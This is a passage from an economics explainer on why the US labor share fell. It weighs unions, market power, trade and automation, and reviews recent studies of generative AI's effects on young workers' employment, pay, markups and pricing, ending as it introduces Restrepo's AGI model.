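Other economists study a whole economy over time, which avoids the wage problem, but they must assume in advance how each cause behaves. Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2022), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, find that automation was the main cause of the US decline and that rising markups were important in the last 20 years. Bazot and Guerreiro (2025), in *A decomposition of the labor share decline in the US business sector*, also find a large role for automation, along with a shift of rents from workers to owners.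 Rising markups and weaker bargaining power are hard to separate because both raise profits.

### Weaker unions and bargaining power

Suppose a firm produces $100 of output, of which workers get $60, capital gets its normal return of $30, and $10 is pure profit. Workers get $8 of their $60 only because they have a union. If the union disappears and the firm stops paying this premium, the labor share falls to 52% and pure profit rises to $18, while the firm's price, output and machines stay the same. An economist who calculates the markup from the profit share, as Barkai did, would see it rise from 1.11 to 1.22 and might conclude that the firm had gained power over its customers.

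Stansbury and Summers think this happened across the American economy. Private-sector union membership fell from about a third of workers in the 1950s to 24% in 1973 and 6% in 2019. They added up the extra pay workers receive for belonging to a union, working at a large firm or working in a high-paying industry. The total fell from 12% of nonfinancial corporations' net value added in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s, which is more than enough to explain the fall in the net labor share. They also took a model that other economists had used to infer rising markups and showed that it fits the data equally well if markups stay constant and workers lose bargaining power.

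Among 51 industries, those where this extra pay shrank most also had larger falls in the labor share and larger increases in profitability. That is weak evidence about causes, because the extra pay is itself part of the labor share. The argument from unemployment is stronger. Firms with more power over customers would have restricted output and hired less, and employers with more power over wages would also have hired less. Weaker bargaining power for workers makes hiring cheaper, which fits the period from 1997 to 2019, when unemployment was below 5% in nearly half of the years and inflation stayed low. However, an aging workforce could also have contributed to low unemployment, since older workers are less often unemployed.

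Grossman and Oberfield report that Henry Farber and colleagues studied a longer period, going back to 1929, and found higher labor shares in states with more union members. The link held when they used only the growth in membership that followed the 1935 law protecting unions and the government's support for unions in defense plants during the Second World War.

The effect of unions on the labor share depends on what they bargain over. If a union sets the wage and the firm decides how many people to employ, a higher wage raises the labor share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one. If it is above one, the firm replaces so many workers that their share falls. Cheaper capital lowers the labor share only if the elasticity is above one. Weaker unions and cheaper capital can therefore both explain the fall only if unions also protect jobs or slow the adoption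 of machines.

The decline of unions does not match the timing of the labor share's fall well. Most of the decline in union membership came before 2000, but Karabarbounis finds that the corporate labor share fell by only 0.1 points a decade between 1971 and 1995, compared with 3.3 points a decade from 1996 to 2022. Unions also had few private-sector members left to lose when the labor share fell again after the pandemic. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reports that the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli found that the return on capital has been higher since the pandemic than before it. But workers can lose bargaining power in other ways, and Stansbury and Summers also blame pressure from shareholders and the outsourcing of jobs.

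The evidence from other countries is mixed. Karabarbounis points out that the labor share fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where collective bargaining still covers most workers. Stansbury and Summers reply that the decline was much larger in the United States than in other rich countries with similar technology and trade. But the declines are similar in Karabarbounis's figures. The median of 27 countries lost 6.7 points between 1980 and 2019, and his trends for the United States imply a loss of about 7. If rents on homes distort other countries' corporate figures, as Gutiérrez and Piton argue, the United States may still be an exception.

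It is also unclear whether unions declined independently of trade and technology. Stansbury and Summers note that membership fell at similar rates in industries with and without foreign competition, and followed different paths in countries with similar technology. This suggests that law and management practices mattered. But automation can also eliminate the extra pay directly, as Acemoglu and Restrepo found, so the two estimates may count some of the same lost income.

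### Employers' power over wages

When workers have few other places to work, a firm can also hold their wages below what they contribute. Grossman and Oberfield cite strong evidence that this happens. For example, wages grew more slowly after hospital mergers that left skilled staff with fewer local employers.

Employers' power over wages can explain a falling labor share only if that power has grown. Most of the studies Grossman and Oberfield review find that local labor markets have become less concentrated over the last few decades. Karabarbounis thinks workers have become more mobile, partly because the internet made it easier to look for jobs. Employers' power probably explains why the labor share is lower than it would be in a competitive labor market, but not why it fell.

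### Trade

Imports can lower the labor share if firms move labor-intensive work abroad. The timing fits in American manufacturing, where the labor share fell steeply as imports from China grew in the 2000s. Michael Elsby and colleagues found that labor shares fell more in industries where imports grew more. But Autor and colleagues found that the labor share did not fall more in the manufacturing industries most exposed to Chinese competition.

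Trade is also a weak explanation for the decline in other countries. In the standard theory, a country with plentiful labor specializes in labor-intensive goods when it opens to trade, so its labor share should rise. But the share fell in China and India. It also fell in American industries with little foreign competition, such as construction. Harrison's results fit the theory better, because higher exports went with lower labor shares in Sweden and higher ones in Hungary and South Korea.

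Trade may have had a broader effect by making equipment cheaper everywhere. Trade would then be one of the causes of automation and cheaper capital, and counting it separately would add to the overcounting.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the effects each proposed cause would have if nothing else changed. A ✓ means the data match the effect, a ✗ means they don't, and a ? means the evidence is too weak or disputed to tell.

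| Explanation | Average real wage | Pure profit | Capital share | Typical firm's labor share | Productivity | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms automate in competitive markets | Up a little ? | No change ✗ | Up ? | Up ✓ | Up a little ? | Down ? |
| Markups rise at all firms | Down ? | Up ✓ | Down ? | Down ✗ | Flat or down ? | Up ? |
| Sales move to productive firms with high markups | Up ? | Up ✓ | Down ? | Up ✓ | Up ✗ | Down ? |
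| Workers lose bargaining power | Down ? | Up ✓ | No change ? | Down, mainly at large firms ? | No change ? | No change ? |
| Employers gain power over wages | Down ? | Up ✓ | Unclear | Down ✗ | Down ? | Up ? |
| Firms move work abroad | Unclear | No change ✗ | Up ? | Down ✗ | Up ? | Down ? |
| **What the data show** | Up, but less than productivity | Up, by a disputed amount | Between −7 and +3.5 points, 1984–2014 | Flat or up in most sectors | Slow growth since the mid-2000s | Conflicting |

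We can't use wages to tell the explanations apart, because nobody can observe what pay would otherwise have been. Prices are only slightly more useful. Kehrig and Vincent found high prices at factories with low labor shares, which suggests market power, but overall inflation was low for most of the period.

The capital share would be the best test, but its direction since the 1980s depends on the return that economists assume investors require.

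The two most useful columns are pure profit and the typical firm's labor share. Pure profit rose, so automation or trade in fully competitive markets can't be the whole explanation. The typical firm's labor share did not fall in most sectors, which is evidence against causes that affect all firms alike. The three remaining causes operate mainly through large firms. They are automation by large firms, a shift of sales toward firms with high markups, and the loss of extra pay at large firms. That extra pay has fallen by about a third since the 1980s, so weaker bargaining power could have lowered labor shares at large firms without affecting the typical firm.

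### Was it technology or market power?

Grossman and Oberfield suggest that technology and market power may well both be responsible. If new technology mostly benefits large firms, it both lowers their need for labor and strengthens their position against smaller rivals.

In the labor share formula, a large firm with an elasticity of 0.75 and a markup of 1.25 has a labor share of 60%. Suppose it buys software that its rivals can't afford. Its elasticity falls to 0.66 because the software does some of the work, and its markup rises to 1.375 because its costs fall while its rivals' don't. Its labor share is now 48%. An economist who compares firms with and without the software would attribute the 12-point fall to technology. Another who compares firms with rising and steady markups would attribute the same 12 points to market power, so adding the two estimates would count the fall twice.

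Grossman and Oberfield are probably right about the origin of much of the decline. Karabarbounis also thinks technology is the most plausible underlying cause and worked partly by changing competition. But a single cause can send income to different people. In this example, about 5 points of the fall come from the higher markup and 7 from the lower elasticity, and a government can respond to each differently.

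The effect of a tax on profits depends on whether they come from market power. Suppose a project costs $100 and investors need at least $10 a year to fund it. If market power lets the firm earn $18, a 50% tax on the $8 of pure profit takes $4, and the project still goes ahead. If competition holds earnings to $10, there is no pure profit to tax, and a tax on the normal return would stop the project unless prices rose. To tax only pure profit, a government would have to know how much of the $18 pays for software or failed projects that the accounts don't record.

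Competition policy depends on whether rivals can obtain the technology. If a dominant firm keeps them from getting data or reaching customers, regulators can remove the barrier, and prices should fall. If rivals can already buy the same machines, the savings reach customers without intervention, and the labor share stays low. The OECD working paper *Labour share developments over the past two decades* found that, in countries where the labor share had fallen, the labor share of the most productive firms fell mainly because new firms with low labor shares joined the group, not because firms already in it cut theirs. This suggests that markets were still open to newcomers, though the paper covers the years before generative AI.

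Stansbury and Summers argue that limiting firms' market power may do little if workers' loss of bargaining power is the main problem. They suggest stronger unions or a greater say for workers in how companies are run, but warn that this could raise unemployment. Automation increases that risk, because higher wages give firms more reason to replace the workers who earn them.

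## What has AI done so far to jobs and wages?

Most of the fall in the labor share came before AI could have caused it. Generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request, spread through workplaces only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Axios, the labor share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. If it was in that range in late 2022, between 7 and 10 points of the 10.9-point fall since 2000 had already happened.

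AI may not have caused the rest of the fall either. Daco, the economist Roytburg interviewed, thinks most of the recent productivity gains came before the AI boom. Joel Prakken, writing for Haver Analytics in mid-2026, corrected labor's share for customs duties, which lower the official figure, and found that it had not fallen since ChatGPT's release. The official share has dropped again since he wrote.

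The Indeed Hiring Lab, the job-search site's research arm, suggests that AI is contributing to the decline in the labor share. Output per hour rose 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Investment in software, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses as a proxy for AI adoption, grew 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024, much faster than any other type of investment. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital can't explain, slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. The Hiring Lab concludes that AI has raised output per hour through capital spending, and that the gains may be going to investors.

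However, more than half of the 2019–2024 period came before ChatGPT, so much of that software spending had little to do with generative AI. Extra capital also lowers the labor share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one, and most studies find that it is below one. Buying AI hardware from abroad doesn't lower the share in the year of purchase either, because each imported server adds as much to imports as to investment and leaves measured output unchanged. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023.

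### How many firms and workers use AI?

Surveys in late 2025 gave very different estimates of AI use. TechInformed summarizes a Federal Reserve staff note that compares three of them. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI, another survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and the Atlanta Fed estimated that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted it.

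All three can be true. Suppose nine shops with two employees each don't use AI, and one company with 100 employees does. Then only 10% of the firms use AI, but 85% of the workers work at a firm that does, and perhaps half of those workers use it themselves. The surveys also set different thresholds for what counts as use.

Adoption has grown since then. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that a quarter of businesses now use AI, according to the Census Bureau. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

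AI can reduce workers' income in three ways. Employers can hire fewer people, pay less for the same job, or use the possibility of replacing workers with AI to hold pay down, even if they never replace anyone.

### Fewer hires

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, which depends on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up.

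Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

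The gap comes from hiring. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Declines in employment are larger in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, emphasized a 13% relative decline after adjusting for anything that affected a whole firm. The current version emphasizes a simpler comparison without this adjustment, which showed a 15% gap in July 2025. The adjusted estimates have become less stable. In the first version, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 11% relative to the least exposed, but the same method applied to the current data gives about 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable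 from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at about 12%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in a summary of the revision that they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused, and three of their findings show why.

- Exposed occupations employ many more graduates than other occupations. After controlling for education, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is more accurate if graduates' job prospects worsened for other reasons. The larger one is more accurate if AI replaces the knowledge that people learn in college, because the control then removes part of AI's effect.
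- Young workers in exposed occupations gained 13 points on others early in the pandemic, then lost 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain, which leaves about 17 to explain.
- The gap is much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind by 2.2 points in the survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, and by 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both. They disagree mostly about education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

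The gap is therefore well established in office industries but uncertain elsewhere.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether such a gap is unusual. They used public employment records by industry and state to compare young workers with older ones in exposed and other industries. By the end of 2025, young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16%. With the same classification, they found gaps of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for the 2008–2009 recession and its aftermath. Generative AI did not exist then, so a weak market for new hires can produce a similar gap without it.

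Employment of older workers in exposed industries also fell in those recessions, whereas this time it held steady or rose slightly. That fits the view that AI replaces beginners' work, but the estimate for older workers is imprecise. Meng and Chen also found a gap of about 12% in the government's monthly household survey, but the gap shrank to 2% when they weighted every combination of occupation and state equally.

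Other researchers disagree about when the decline began. A review by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes work showing that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and that rising interest rates fit the timing better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate.

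### Do the firms that use AI hire fewer people?

If AI causes the gap between junior and senior employment, the gap should be larger at firms that use AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found this pattern. Junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors.

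In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no such pattern in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development, accounting and customer support, and received about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay, hours and occupation through December 2024. They compared workplaces that encouraged AI chatbot use with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

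Early-career employment fell in several of these occupations, as it did in the United States, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged AI. Within the margin of error, encouraging AI could have lowered young workers' share of jobs at those workplaces by at most a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged AI, so this effect could explain at most 0.14 points of the total decline of about 0.6 points.

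Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger infer AI adoption from job postings that ask for AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such postings capture ordinary use of chatbots. Their Danish study asked workers directly, which is more reliable, but it would miss firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. Its data also end in 2024, so they are a poor guide to the effects of the more capable systems released since.

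### Lower pay for the same job

Humlum and Vestergaard also compared the earnings of workers who used chatbots with those of similar workers who didn't. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The two groups' earnings have moved together since then, and the study rules out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. This is also true of people who use chatbots every day or say they save more than an hour a day. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%.

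American studies disagree about how AI has affected pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations that make heavy use of Claude, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. They estimate a loss of 24.3% for service workers, which is hard to believe because few firms used AI at the time. Their method also attributes to AI anything else that changed in these occupations after 2023.

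The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations. It also found that weekly pay had risen 8.5% since the fall of 2022 in the most exposed tenth of industries, compared with 7.5% nationally. However, average pay rises when firms hire fewer beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. The Dallas Express reports that the same research linked exposure to weaker wage growth in occupations where experienced workers earn little more than beginners.

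Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the problem of changing averages by following people who stayed at the same firm. Among these workers, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in young workers' employment. The ADP records don't include bonuses or stock, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that AI affects.

### Why faster work need not raise pay

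In experiments, chatbots have made people much faster at particular tasks, yet pay has hardly moved, partly because each task is only a small part of a job. If a task fills a tenth of the working week and a chatbot cuts the time it takes by 30%, the worker saves 3% of the week, which was the average time saving in the 2025 version of the Danish study.

The employer then has to turn the saved time into something it can sell. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking AI output or detecting homework that students had written with AI. If that extra work doesn't bring in more revenue, the employer has no gain to share with workers.

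Even when revenue rises, employers pay what it takes to keep a worker, which depends on what other employers would offer. If everyone in an occupation has the same chatbot, it gives no worker a scarce skill to bargain with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a theory by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it takes over the easy ones, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay can rise while employment falls. If it takes over the difficult ones, more people can do the job and pay falls. These two effects on pay may currently offset each other.

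Humlum and Vestergaard found gains for people who changed jobs. Chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Too few users moved to change the average. People often change occupations for better pay, so AI may not have caused the whole gain.

### Weaker bargaining

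An employer can also benefit from AI without using it. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour, could earn $24 elsewhere and brings in $35 for the firm. An AI system that could do the job for $28 an hour then comes on the market. The firm can now refuse to pay more than $28, and the worker is still better off staying. The firm's profit rises by $2 an hour and the labor share falls.

This effect is harder to detect than the other two because the threat applies at every firm in the industry, whether or not the firm uses AI. Comparing users with non-users would therefore show no difference. Employers also rarely cut wages outright, so workers would instead get smaller raises over several years.

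There is only indirect evidence that the threat of AI is holding down pay. In Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026), the JPMorgan strategist Phil Camporeale says that workers in exposed sectors are "more desperate in a way to keep their jobs" and ask for less. Axios adds that fewer people are quitting than during the pandemic recovery. But quits are down across the whole economy, and workers are less likely to quit whenever hiring is slow. In Denmark, 99.5% of workers who didn't use chatbots said that AI had not affected their earnings, although they may not know whether they would otherwise have received a raise.

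### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

A company that says it is cutting jobs because of AI may have other reasons. AI sounds better to investors than falling sales or excessive hiring a few years earlier. A company may also cut staff to pay for data centers, and truthfully call the layoffs AI-related even though AI has not taken over anyone's work.

Announcements also miss firms that stop replacing people who leave, which is the pattern in the ADP data. Unemployment claims are better evidence because they don't depend on the company's explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of such claims in California, by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues, that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. According to CFO Dive, an International Labor Organization review of research from seven countries found little evidence so far of large-scale job losses directly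 attributable to generative AI.

### How large would an effect have to be to show up?

Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two of them. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

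The table gives rough estimates of how much several possible effects would lower a labor share of 53% if total output did not change. The first three rows use findings from the studies above, and the last two are hypothetical.

| Possible effect of AI | Fall in the labor share |
|---|---|
| AI caused the whole 19% gap for young workers, who earn 60% of average pay | Less than 0.4 points in total |
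| Exposed workers lose $28 billion a year, as Edlich and Slok estimate | About 0.1 points in total |
| Pay falls by 2% in occupations that receive a fifth of all pay, as the 11 Danish occupations do | About 0.2 points in total |
| AI takes over 5% of the work people do, spread over ten years | About 0.3 points a year |
| AI takes over 10% of the work people do within two years | About 2.7 points a year |

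The first three effects are all smaller than the 0.6-point revision that the Bureau of Labor Statistics made to a single quarter's figure in November 2026. So we can't tell from the official labor share whether AI has already reduced workers' income by the amounts in these studies. The slow takeover in the fourth row would also be hard to detect, because the labor share was already falling by about 0.3–0.4 points a year between 2000 and late 2022. The rapid takeover in the last row would be visible within about a year.

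Economists can detect smaller changes with payroll records, especially in hiring, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month. But ADP's clients are not a representative sample, and the young workers missing from their payrolls may have found jobs at small or new firms that the sample doesn't cover. To settle that, economists would need frequent records of every worker's age and occupation, which the United States doesn't collect.

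## Does AI give the firms that use it more market power?

AI can lower the labor share without taking over anyone's work if it lets firms charge more relative to their costs. This section covers the retailers, banks and manufacturers that buy AI or build it for their own use, not the companies that supply it.

### Why AI could help large firms or small ones

To use AI well, a firm has to reorganize work, train staff and protect its data. Large firms can spread these fixed costs over more sales, as they could with earlier software and machines. They also have more data. A bank with ten million borrowers can predict defaults from far more cases than a local lender can, and better predictions may bring it more customers and still more data.

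General-purpose models help smaller firms catch up. A shop can pay a monthly fee for a system that answers customers, without hiring data scientists. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (2025) argues that AI may make it cheaper to enter a market and let firms compete at a smaller scale. Established firms can also find it harder to change than new ones. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021 and found that AI reduced productivity at first and that young firms coped better than older ones.

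In *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026) argue that cheaper computing helps firms that already have a lot of data, while easier access to processed data reduces concentration. In their model, raw data, such as a million unsorted customer emails, is useful only to a firm with enough computing power to learn from it, but firms can use processed data with little computing of their own. Their results for 2000–2023 matched both predictions around the 2006 launch of Amazon's cloud computing service and the 2017 introduction of transformers, the design behind today's language models.

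### AI use, concentration and markups since 2010

In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured AI investment by the share of a company's staff whose résumés showed AI skills. Among listed American companies outside the technology sector, those that added AI staff faster between 2010 and 2018 also grew faster. A difference of one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between companies, was associated with about 20% more sales and 18% more employment. Companies that were already large gained the most.

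The growth came from new products. Companies that invested in AI registered more trademarks and product patents, but their sales per worker did not change, and their cost of goods sold rose almost as much as their sales. Industries that added AI staff faster also became more concentrated. For each standard deviation of growth in AI staff, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points more, though Babina and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this.

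In an incomplete draft, *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) extend the comparison to 2025. They count a firm as investing in AI when it advertises jobs that require skills such as machine learning or prompt engineering. Such jobs grew from about 0.5% of all US job postings in 2010 to 2.6% in 2025. They use the accounts of listed companies to compare narrowly defined industries. The table shows how much more each measure rose in industries where AI's share of job postings grew by one standard deviation more. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

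| Industries and period | Largest firm's share of sales | Concentration index | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five firms, 2010–2018 | +8.1 points | +30% | +5% |
| At least five firms, 2019–2025 | +0.1 points* | +1%* | +4% |
| All industries, 2010–2018 | +5.6 points | +23% | 0%* |
| All industries, 2019–2025 | −1.8 points* | −2%* | +4% |

The concentration index is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, so it rises when a few firms take more of the sales. AI use was associated with rising concentration before 2019 but not afterward. AI use is clearly linked to markups in the later period, but in the earlier period the link disappears when the comparison includes industries with fewer than five firms.

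These are correlations, and the job postings miss firms that only subscribe to a chatbot. The accounts leave out small private firms, so the figures can't show whether those firms are catching up. The size of the early estimates for the largest firm is doubtful because they are several times those of Babina and colleagues.

AI may have begun to lower costs in the later period, which would raise markups if firms kept part of the savings. *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a University of Maryland summary of newer research, reports that from 2018 to 2024, each standard deviation increase in a company's AI investment was associated with productivity growth about one percentage point a year faster.

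### Why concentration could rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which more productive firms are larger and each firm decides whether to pay a fixed cost to use AI. Firms that pay can replace some ordinary labor with AI and workers skilled in using it. Customers become less sensitive to price as a firm grows, so larger firms set higher markups.

At first only the largest firms adopt AI. As AI gets cheaper, they use more of it, cut their costs and take sales from other firms, so concentration rises. Eventually AI is cheap enough for smaller firms to adopt, and they win back some of those sales. In a model of this process with values that roughly match US data, the share of sales going to the largest tenth of firms peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. The Census Bureau estimated that about 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and its figure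 has since reached a quarter, so concentration should already be falling.

The 15% figure for the peak is uncertain. In the matched model, 15.2% of firms use AI, so it describes an economy at the peak, not past it. The peak's position may also depend on how Firooz and colleagues measure concentration. Firms in the model adopt in order of size, so once 10% have adopted, every new adopter competes with the largest tenth. Concentration also rises and then falls when they measure it by the largest 1% of firms, so the general pattern does not depend on using the largest tenth.

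In the simulations, the change in the average markup depends on why firms adopt AI. If AI becomes better and cheaper, the average markup keeps rising, because each improvement lowers costs for the large firms that already use AI. If the fixed cost of adopting it falls, perhaps because AI tools become easier to install, existing users gain little. The average markup then rises while the new adopters are large, and falls once smaller firms with low markups gain sales.

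Firooz and colleagues infer from the steady link between AI and markups that cheaper AI has driven most adoption so far. A 2026 OECD report also attributes faster adoption to progress in AI models and falling prices for a given quality. But ready-made chatbots reduce the fixed cost of adoption, so lower prices and lower fixed costs have probably both contributed.

In this model, AI raises markups mainly while some firms use it and others don't, because a firm's markup depends on its size relative to other firms. If all firms used AI on the same terms, their costs would fall in the same proportion and their relative sizes would return to what they were before AI. Markups would too, apart from the effect of income from selling data. So even if AI kept getting cheaper, markups would stop rising before every firm had adopted it.

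### Falling concentration and a falling labor share

Concentration can fall while markups rise. For example, this happens if AI cuts costs at a large firm and its smaller rivals, they all keep part of the savings, and the rivals win a little business from the large firm.

| | Large firm, before | Large firm, after | Smaller rivals, before | Smaller rivals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | $50 | $48 | $50 | $52 |
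| Wages | $30 | $25 | $36 | $34 |
| Capital, including AI | $10 | $11 | $9 | $11 |
| Pure profit | $10 | $12 | $5 | $7 |
| Markup | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Labor share | 60% | 52% | 72% | 65% |

The large firm loses market share, but the industry's labor share still falls from 66% to 59%. By the labor share formula, higher markups cause about 3 of the 7 percentage points and AI taking over work causes about 4. Sales move to the smaller rivals, which pay more of their income to workers, but this alone would have raised the labor share by only a quarter of a point.

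In the decades before AI, the typical firm's labor share held steady or rose in most sectors, while sales moved to firms with low labor shares. If AI spreads widely, labor shares could fall at typical firms too.

Firooz and colleagues do not report how the national labor share changes, but their figures allow a rough estimate for a firm that adopts AI.

1. Workers with AI skills hold 2.56% of jobs in the model, all of them at adopting firms, which employ 34% of workers. They therefore hold about 7.6% of the jobs at those firms. Because they earn 1.6 times as much as others, they receive about 12% of the pay.
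2. The model assumes that firms spend $3 on AI for every $7 they pay these workers. AI therefore costs about 5% as much as all pay, and labor's part of the firm's costs falls from 100% to about 95%.
3. Given how easily AI and skilled workers replace other labor in the model, using this much AI lowers a firm's costs by about 6%.
4. A firm of average size then cuts its price by about 5%, and its markup rises from 1.16 to 1.18.

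The firm's labor share falls from 86% (1 / 1.16) to 81% (0.95 / 1.18). About 4 of those 5 points come from paying for AI instead of workers, and about 1 comes from the higher markup. So even in a model designed to study market power, automation causes most of the fall in an adopting firm's labor share. This result depends on the split between AI and skilled workers, which Firooz and colleagues assumed rather than estimated. Some of the spending on AI may also become pure profit for its suppliers.

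The measured link between AI and markups is weak evidence of market power, as the same firm shows. Firooz and colleagues calculate a company's markup by dividing its sales by its cost of goods sold. If the firm records its AI and the staff who run it as overhead, its cost of goods sold covers only its other workers. Its measured markup then rises from 1.16 to 1.40, although its true markup is 1.18. Automation, rather than market power, could therefore explain some of the 4% rise in the regressions. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI.

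Firooz and colleagues also calculate that a subsidy of about 3% of AI-using firms' revenue would benefit the economy as much as a 0.35% rise in consumption would, even though it would raise the average markup. The economy would benefit because large firms with high markups produce too little, and the subsidy would lead them to produce more. But the model has one representative household that receives all wages and profits, so it cannot show whether workers would lose when income moves to owners.

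### Prices set by AI

AI can also raise markups without lowering costs, by helping firms choose their prices. *The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies companies that advertise pricing jobs requiring AI skills. Between 2010 and 2024, these jobs grew more than tenfold as a share of all pricing jobs, but the share peaked at only 1.5%. The practice extends well beyond online shops, with Johnson & Johnson, JPMorgan Chase and General Motors among the companies that post the most such jobs (Kansas City Fed, 2026).

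Suppose one customer would pay $10 and another $8 for a product that costs $4 in wages to make. A seller that has to charge everyone the same price profits most at $8 and takes in $16. If an algorithm can tell the customers apart, the seller charges each the most they would pay and takes in $18, so the first customer pays $2 more for the same product. The markup rises from 2 to 2.25 times cost, and the labor share falls from 50% to 44%.

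Personal prices can also raise the labor share. If the second customer would pay only $6, a seller with a single price would charge $10 and sell only to the first. With personal prices it sells to both, so output doubles, the average markup falls from 2.5 to 2 and the labor share rises from 40% to 50%.

Adams and colleagues found that markups rose slightly. For each extra percentage point of AI jobs among a company's pricing jobs, its markup grew by an additional 0.26% between 2010 and 2023. At Amazon, where AI jobs are about 15% of pricing jobs, that would imply a rise of about 4%. Only the middle third of companies by size had a detectable gain in markups, while the largest third had the biggest gains in sales. Algorithmic pricing may therefore lower the national labor share partly by moving sales to large companies, which tend to pay a smaller share of their income to workers.

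This comparison would miss much of the effect if pricing software led rivals to stop undercutting one another, because prices would then also rise at companies that don't use it. Economists have studied that possibility in markets such as gasoline and rental housing, where many landlords use the same software from RealPage.

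## If AI could do nearly all work, would the labor share fall even in competitive markets?

Firms need some advantage over their rivals to raise their markups with AI, but the labor share could fall much further even if no firm had such an advantage. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what would happen if computers could do every kind of economically valuable work, his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He assumes that all markets are competitive and finds that the labor share still falls toward zero.

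### How the model works

Restrepo starts from the task model that he and Acemoglu use to explain past automation. He assumes that enough compute can do any task, though some tasks need far more than others, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The labor share then falls in four steps.

1. **Computers take on all essential work.** Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy, growing food or doing science. The number of workers is fixed, so if only people did one of these jobs, its price would climb until firms found it worthwhile to use compute as well. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at its present scale while the rest of the economy grows, and people may keep it to themselves.
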